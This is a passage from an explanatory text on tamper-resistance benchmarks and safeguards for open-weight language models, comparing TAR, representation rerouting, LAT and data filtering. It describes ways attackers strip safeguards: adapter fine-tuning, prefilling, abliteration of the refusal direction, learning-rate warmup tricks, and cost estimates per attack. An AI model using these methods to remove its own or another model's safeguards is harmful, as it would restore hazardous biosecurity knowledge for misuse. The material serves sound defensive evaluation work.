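TamperBench covers only refusals and reports the model as the attack leaves it. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure hazardous knowledge instead, and they do it repeatedly during the attack. They fine-tune all the weights for 500 steps and test the model at the start and after every 100 steps. Safety $S(t)$ is the error rate on WMDP's biosecurity questions after $t$ steps. Capability $C(t)$ is the average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of science questions. The score at each step is the product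 $S(t)\,C(t)$, and the score for an attack of $T$ steps is the area under that curve, which they call the tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

The paper's formula doesn't divide by $T$, the length of the attack, but its published scores are all below 1, which makes sense only if they include that division.

Here is an invented attack of 200 steps.

| Step | Safety | Capability | Product |
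|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an average product of 0.54 over the first hundred steps and 0.29 over the next hundred. The normalised area is the average of the two, 0.415.

Multiplying safety by capability at each step means that a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. If a model were safe but useless early in the attack and capable but unsafe later, its average safety and average capability could both be fairly high, even though it was never both safe and useful.

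### What a single area can hide

In the example, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in the last hundred steps, but the score of 0.415 doesn't show this. Two more invented models, tested for 500 steps, show how a late collapse can mislead a developer. Both keep a capability of 0.6 throughout. Model A answers 25% of the hazardous questions correctly up to step 400, and 70% by step 500. Model B stays at 35% for the whole attack.

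| Model | Product up to step 400 | Product at step 500 | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Model A scores higher, but an attacker who completes all 500 steps ends up with a model that has 70% accuracy from A and only 35% from B. If the test had stopped at step 400, A would have scored 0.45, and the results would not have shown the collapse. The attacker decides when to stop, so averaging over steps has the same flaw as averaging over attacks.

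A model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state, as Dahlgren and Muhamed argue. A test that measures only the final state would miss this difference. But the extra 350 steps may add little time or expense for an attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer should look at the whole curve of safety over fine-tuning steps, and especially at the lowest safety reached while the model is still capable enough to help an attacker.

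### TamperTest's ranking

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, each against four sets of attack data. The table gives six of the scores.

| Model | Normalised area | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, no added defence | 0.358 | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no added defence | 0.334 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LAT | 0.321 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no added defence | 0.316 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with representation rerouting | 0.297 | 6 |
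| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 0.145 | 11 |

An undefended model can come first because the score counts capability as much as safety. A model that answers half of the hazardous questions correctly, with a safety of 0.5 and a capability of 0.72, would score 0.36, about the same as Phi-3-Mini. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini did well because of its carefully selected synthetic training data, but they didn't test this.

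TAR came last even though its safety averaged 0.917, because its capability averaged only 0.144. (The paper's text gives its area as 0.161, which would also be last.) Guessing on four-option questions would give a safety of 0.75, a capability of 0.25 and a score of about 0.19. TAR got fewer answers right than guessing would on both the hazardous and the harmless questions. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, so some of its measured safety is a side effect of damage to the model.

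The differences between the other Llama models are too small to rank them. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size for the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its score changed by 0.022, which is more than the gap between its score and that of either the LAT or the representation rerouting model. They also compared defended versions of Llama 3 with an undefended Llama 3.1, so even a larger gap might have come from the different base model.

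TamperTest doesn't search for the attacker's best settings. All its main attacks use the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which TAR's simulated attackers also used, and most of the attack data comes from TAR's own experiments. The tests leave out attacks that use adapters or low learning rates, which worked best against TAR's biosecurity defence. A new defence could do well in TamperTest and still be vulnerable to those attacks.

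The two frameworks also score a model that breaks under attack in opposite ways. In TamperBench, an attack that destroys the model's general ability doesn't count, so self-destruction helps the defence, whereas in TamperTest the loss of capability lowers the defence's score. A self-destructing method such as SEAM could therefore rank high in TamperBench and low in TamperTest. TamperBench's rule fits better for a developer worried about misuse, because a ruined model is of little use to most attackers. The defence's effect on honest users should be measured by a separate test of the released model, and that test accounts for only a tenth of TamperTest's area.

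Nearly all of these tests involve fine-tuning, but attackers have other options. Casper and colleagues note that no framework yet covers the full range of tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) both report that harmful-response rates on safeguarded models also rose substantially without fine-tuning.

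## What a developer can rely on after releasing the weights

None of the defended models in TamperBench withstood every attack. A developer who is considering a release therefore has to decide whether a safeguard that did well in some tests is enough. For a safeguard trained against simulated attackers, the argument for publishing the weights runs as follows:

1. The simulated attacks include something close to the attacker's best response.
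2. Training finds weights that withstand the simulated attacks.
3. The safety metric measures what the attacker wants from the model.
4. The attacker stays within the budget that the developer assumed.
5. Therefore, an attacker gains little from the released weights.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but they have to stay true for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

### Attacks inside and outside the simulated set

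TAR's biosecurity training didn't simulate the attacker's best option, fine-tuning with adapters, which recovered nearly all the blocked knowledge. Training can still protect against some attacks it didn't simulate. TAR resisted fine-tuning on hazardous text it had never seen, and adding one simulated attack also improved resistance to others. But a developer can't tell in advance which other attacks the safeguard will resist.

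Protection against fine-tuning may not extend to attackers who skip fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested prefilling, which writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue, and abliteration, which removes the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. On models with safeguards such as TAR and SEAM, these attacks raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 97%. They then simulated abliteration during training, which lowered success rates in every setting they tried, but none of the defences they tested brought the rate down to that of an unattacked model.

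A defence can also fail against attacks very similar to those in its training. Qi and colleagues tested the released TAR models by re-running three of TAR's own test attacks, which used the data and learning rate of a simulated attacker but lasted 1,000 steps. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, and each brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions above 60% at least once. An attacker can keep the best run, so averaging the five would hide the failure. The extra length may explain part of the attacks' success, but Qi and colleagues also noticed that the gradients were enormous in the first few steps, and they suspect that these steps wrecked the model before it could learn. When they raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps and then lowered it again, the attack worked consistently. In the earlier example with one weight, steepness likewise stopped only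 an attacker who took large steps.

### What the attacker wants

WMDP is a multiple-choice test, but attackers want the knowledge behind the answers, so a low score supports the argument only if the model lacks that knowledge. Qi and colleagues asked the first released TAR model the biosecurity questions in Llama's chat format and had GPT-4o or a person identify the answer in the full response. Accuracy was above 45%, compared with about 25% in the standard test, which looks only at the probabilities of the four answer letters. The model still had the knowledge, and an attacker could extract it without fine-tuning. The retrained model no longer had this fault.

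The metric can also make a defence look worse than it is. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. An attack that raises a model's score from 25% to 45% may therefore have taught it only to guess well. A developer can check for this by asking for written answers, or by leaving out the questions that other models can guess from the options alone.

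### What an attack costs

Tamirisa and colleagues gave 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker. Estimating how much money those steps would cost helps a developer judge whether an attacker would stop there.

O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks of about 10,000 steps on models with 6.9 billion weights, using 305 million tokens of biology text. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. At $5 per GPU-hour, the rate used in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), each attack would cost about $170.

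One of TAR's 500-step test attacks uses about a fifth as many examples. If the examples were equally long, the attack would cost roughly $40 on an 8-billion-weight model, and all 26 biosecurity attacks would cost about $1,000. An attacker who ignored the limit and ran 10,000 steps would pay about $800. These figures exclude the attacker's time, data collection, and failed runs. For example, an attack that works one time in five takes an average of five runs to succeed, which would cost about $200.

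A sum like this might stop someone acting on impulse, but it won't stop someone preparing to pay for laboratory work, so the budget premise is false at these model sizes for the attackers developers worry about most. Larger models cost more to attack because the computation per token grows with the number of weights. On a model that uses all 120 billion weights for every token, the 305-million-token attack would cost about $3,000. This estimate assumes that a larger model needs as many tokens to recover the knowledge. It may need fewer, since larger models tend to learn more from each example.

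### One release and many attempts

After releasing the weights, the developer never sees attackers' failed attempts, and attackers can keep trying. If each run has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Once an attacker shares the model from a successful run, others can use it without repeating the work.

A developer who keeps the weights private also faces repeated attempts, but can learn from them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, analyse a defender who tests a system in rounds and repairs whatever fails. Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks, and in each round the defender has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of discovering any given attack that still works. If every repair is effective and later changes never undo it, then

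$$P(\text{some attack still works after } t \text{ rounds}) \le N(1-\epsilon)^t.$$

With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of discovering each one per round, the bound falls below 1% after 225 rounds.

A developer can't repair weights after publishing them, so further rounds of searching only help the attackers. Majumdar and Chavan also treat quick repair as a way to shorten a compromise that the defender failed to prevent, but a developer can't end a compromise of published weights.

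The developer can still patch the next release. But anyone satisfied with the old model's abilities can keep using the old weights, so the patch protects only the abilities the new model adds. If the new model is much more capable, the patch may be well worth making.

The developer can also fix more weaknesses before release. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer gives partial access first, watches for unexpected uses and revises the safeguards before the full release. During that period, the developer could let outside testers fine-tune copies on its own servers and fix the safeguards they break. How much this helps depends on whether the number of possible attacks is finite. Majumdar and Chavan show that if new attacks keep becoming possible, a defender may eventually block every particular attack and yet always be vulnerable to some other one. The developer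 can't change the published weights after release, so they would remain vulnerable to any attack still open at that point.

### Visible and hidden choices

Moving first can be an advantage in game theory, but publishing weights puts the developer in a weak position because the attacker can see the exact weights before choosing an attack.

Suppose a developer can use defence A or defence B, and an attacker can prepare an attack against only one of them. The developer loses 1 if the attack matches the defence and 0 if it doesn't. If the attacker can see which defence the developer chose, he prepares the matching attack and the developer loses 1. If the developer chooses by tossing a coin and hides the result, either attack matches half the time, so the expected loss is 0.5. The developer could announce in advance that it will toss a coin, because the attacker still wouldn't know how the coin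 landed.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*, treat committing to a single move and committing to a random mix of moves as separate problems. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that a leader who can commit to any mix gets equilibrium payoffs at least as high as those available if both players moved at once. In the example, the developer loses 0.5 by committing to the coin toss, the same as in the simultaneous game, and loses 1 by committing to a visible choice. Von Stengel and Zamir's result doesn't cover the visible choice.

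After releasing the weights, a developer cannot rely on keeping the choice of defence secret. Even if the developer picked a defence at random, the attacker would have the resulting weights and could try an attack against each candidate defence on a copy. Keeping the list of simulated attacks secret has the same problem, because at around $40 per attempt, an attacker can soon find out which attacks the training left out.

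Unpredictability therefore can't protect the developer for long, and the safeguard has to hold against an attacker who knows what it is. If one defence withstands every attack within the attacker's means, revealing it does no harm and may even deter attackers. If no defence is that strong, the developer's best option is the one with the least harmful worst case, as with D2 in the earlier example.

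### What a cost barrier is worth

A safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. Qi and colleagues compare safeguards to burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks, but buyers still find it useful.

The same amount of resistance gives much less protection to model weights than to a safe. A safe that holds out for 15 minutes is valuable to a shop because an alarm may bring the police within that time. Nobody interrupts an attacker who is fine-tuning a model at home, so a safeguard that lasts 15 minutes longer only adds to the attacker's electricity or compute rental bill. A burglar also has to open each safe separately, whereas everybody can use one altered copy of a model.

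The form of the rating is still worth copying because it specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time. A developer could similarly state that a model stayed below 30% on the biosecurity questions in all 20 full fine-tuning runs, across a stated range of learning rates and up to a stated cost, and that the tests excluded adapters. Qi and colleagues urge defenders to limit their claims to specific, well-tested attacks in this way.

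Making a safeguard harder to remove helps more against people who aren't trying hard to remove it. Qi and colleagues distinguish worst-case security, which fails if any attacker succeeds, from average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users who might remove a safeguard by accident. An average over typical fine-tuning runs is a reasonable objective for average-case safety, because a company adapting a model for customer service doesn't search for the settings that do the most damage. A developer could honestly claim success at average-case safety without claiming anything about determined attackers.

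The successful patch for TAR's combined attack also shows that some failures can be fixed. Each failure a developer fixes before release removes an easy option and may push attackers towards methods that take more skill. This is most valuable while no comparable unprotected model is available.

### Filtering the training data

The safeguards discussed so far start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Filtering removes that material from the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. The developer still has to act before the attacker, and earlier than with the other safeguards, but only needs to predict which knowledge would be dangerous, not which optimiser or learning rate an attacker will use.

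O'Brien and colleagues built a filter in two stages. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biosecurity forget set, then ran a simple text search for those terms on every training document. About 92% of the documents contained too few of the terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents read the rest and decided which to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the text search flagged, 8.4% of those in the main training phase.

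The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered versions of 550 billion tokens. To avoid rewarding good guesses, they measured hazardous knowledge on 868 WMDP questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In a harder test, they never showed the model the options together, and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored at chance on that test. Unlike TAR, filtering didn't reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

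The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the defences that O'Brien and colleagues applied after training. One of those defences, representation rerouting, quickly stopped working even under fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged.

This doesn't establish that filtering is ten times as durable as TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it compute-intensive and delicate. Their 10,000-step attack had 20 times as many steps as one of TAR's 500-step tests but used only five times as many examples, because each step used only 16. They also attacked each model with only four runs, two of them with adapters, all at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. A search over attack settings, like TamperBench's, might find a faster attack.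 Filtering should be less sensitive to the settings, though, because a well-chosen learning rate can restore knowledge that is still in a model but can't add facts that were never in its training data.

An attacker can still supply those facts as training data. The longest attack used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the number used in pretraining, so even that attack takes far less compute than training from scratch. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports a similar result for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models of up to 3 billion weights worse at modelling viral proteins, especially the larger models, without harming their performance on other proteins. A fine-tuning run to recover the lost ability costs about $50.

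Developers may be able to increase the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs by doing more during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interleaved ordinary training with steps that raised the model's loss on that text. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the resulting model, with 1 billion weights, needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as a model with filtering alone. Like filtering, this method doesn't simulate an attacker, but it has the same kind of trade-off as TAR because stronger suppression also raises the loss on text the model should handle well. Glarou and Jaggi report that the trade-off improves as models get larger.

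O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the model on false documents about biological threats. This slowed the attacker slightly at best, and often raised the filtered model's score on the hazardous questions. They suspect the false documents familiarised the model with the vocabulary, which helped it guess.

### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well with the relevant abstract in the prompt. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the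 attacker needs help combining many documents into a plan.

Filtering also works better for some harms than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. A model doesn't need special knowledge to write abuse. Even for technical knowledge, the evidence is mixed. One team found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters to explain such differences. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because attackers and defenders learn from the same material. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends combining filtering with other defences, partly because researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which capabilities.

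A developer also has to filter the data before training the model, and may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something important. Fixing the mistake then means filtering again and retraining from the start, while a developer using TAR can add a simulated attack and run another 750 rounds. A filter that removes too much is just as hard to correct. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on that side, so the strict version of their filter also removed many harmless documents.

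*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but considers it the safer option while defences added after training remain weak. For closed models, it suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. An open-weight developer could similarly publish only the filtered weights and serve the full model from its own computers, where it can still fix failures.
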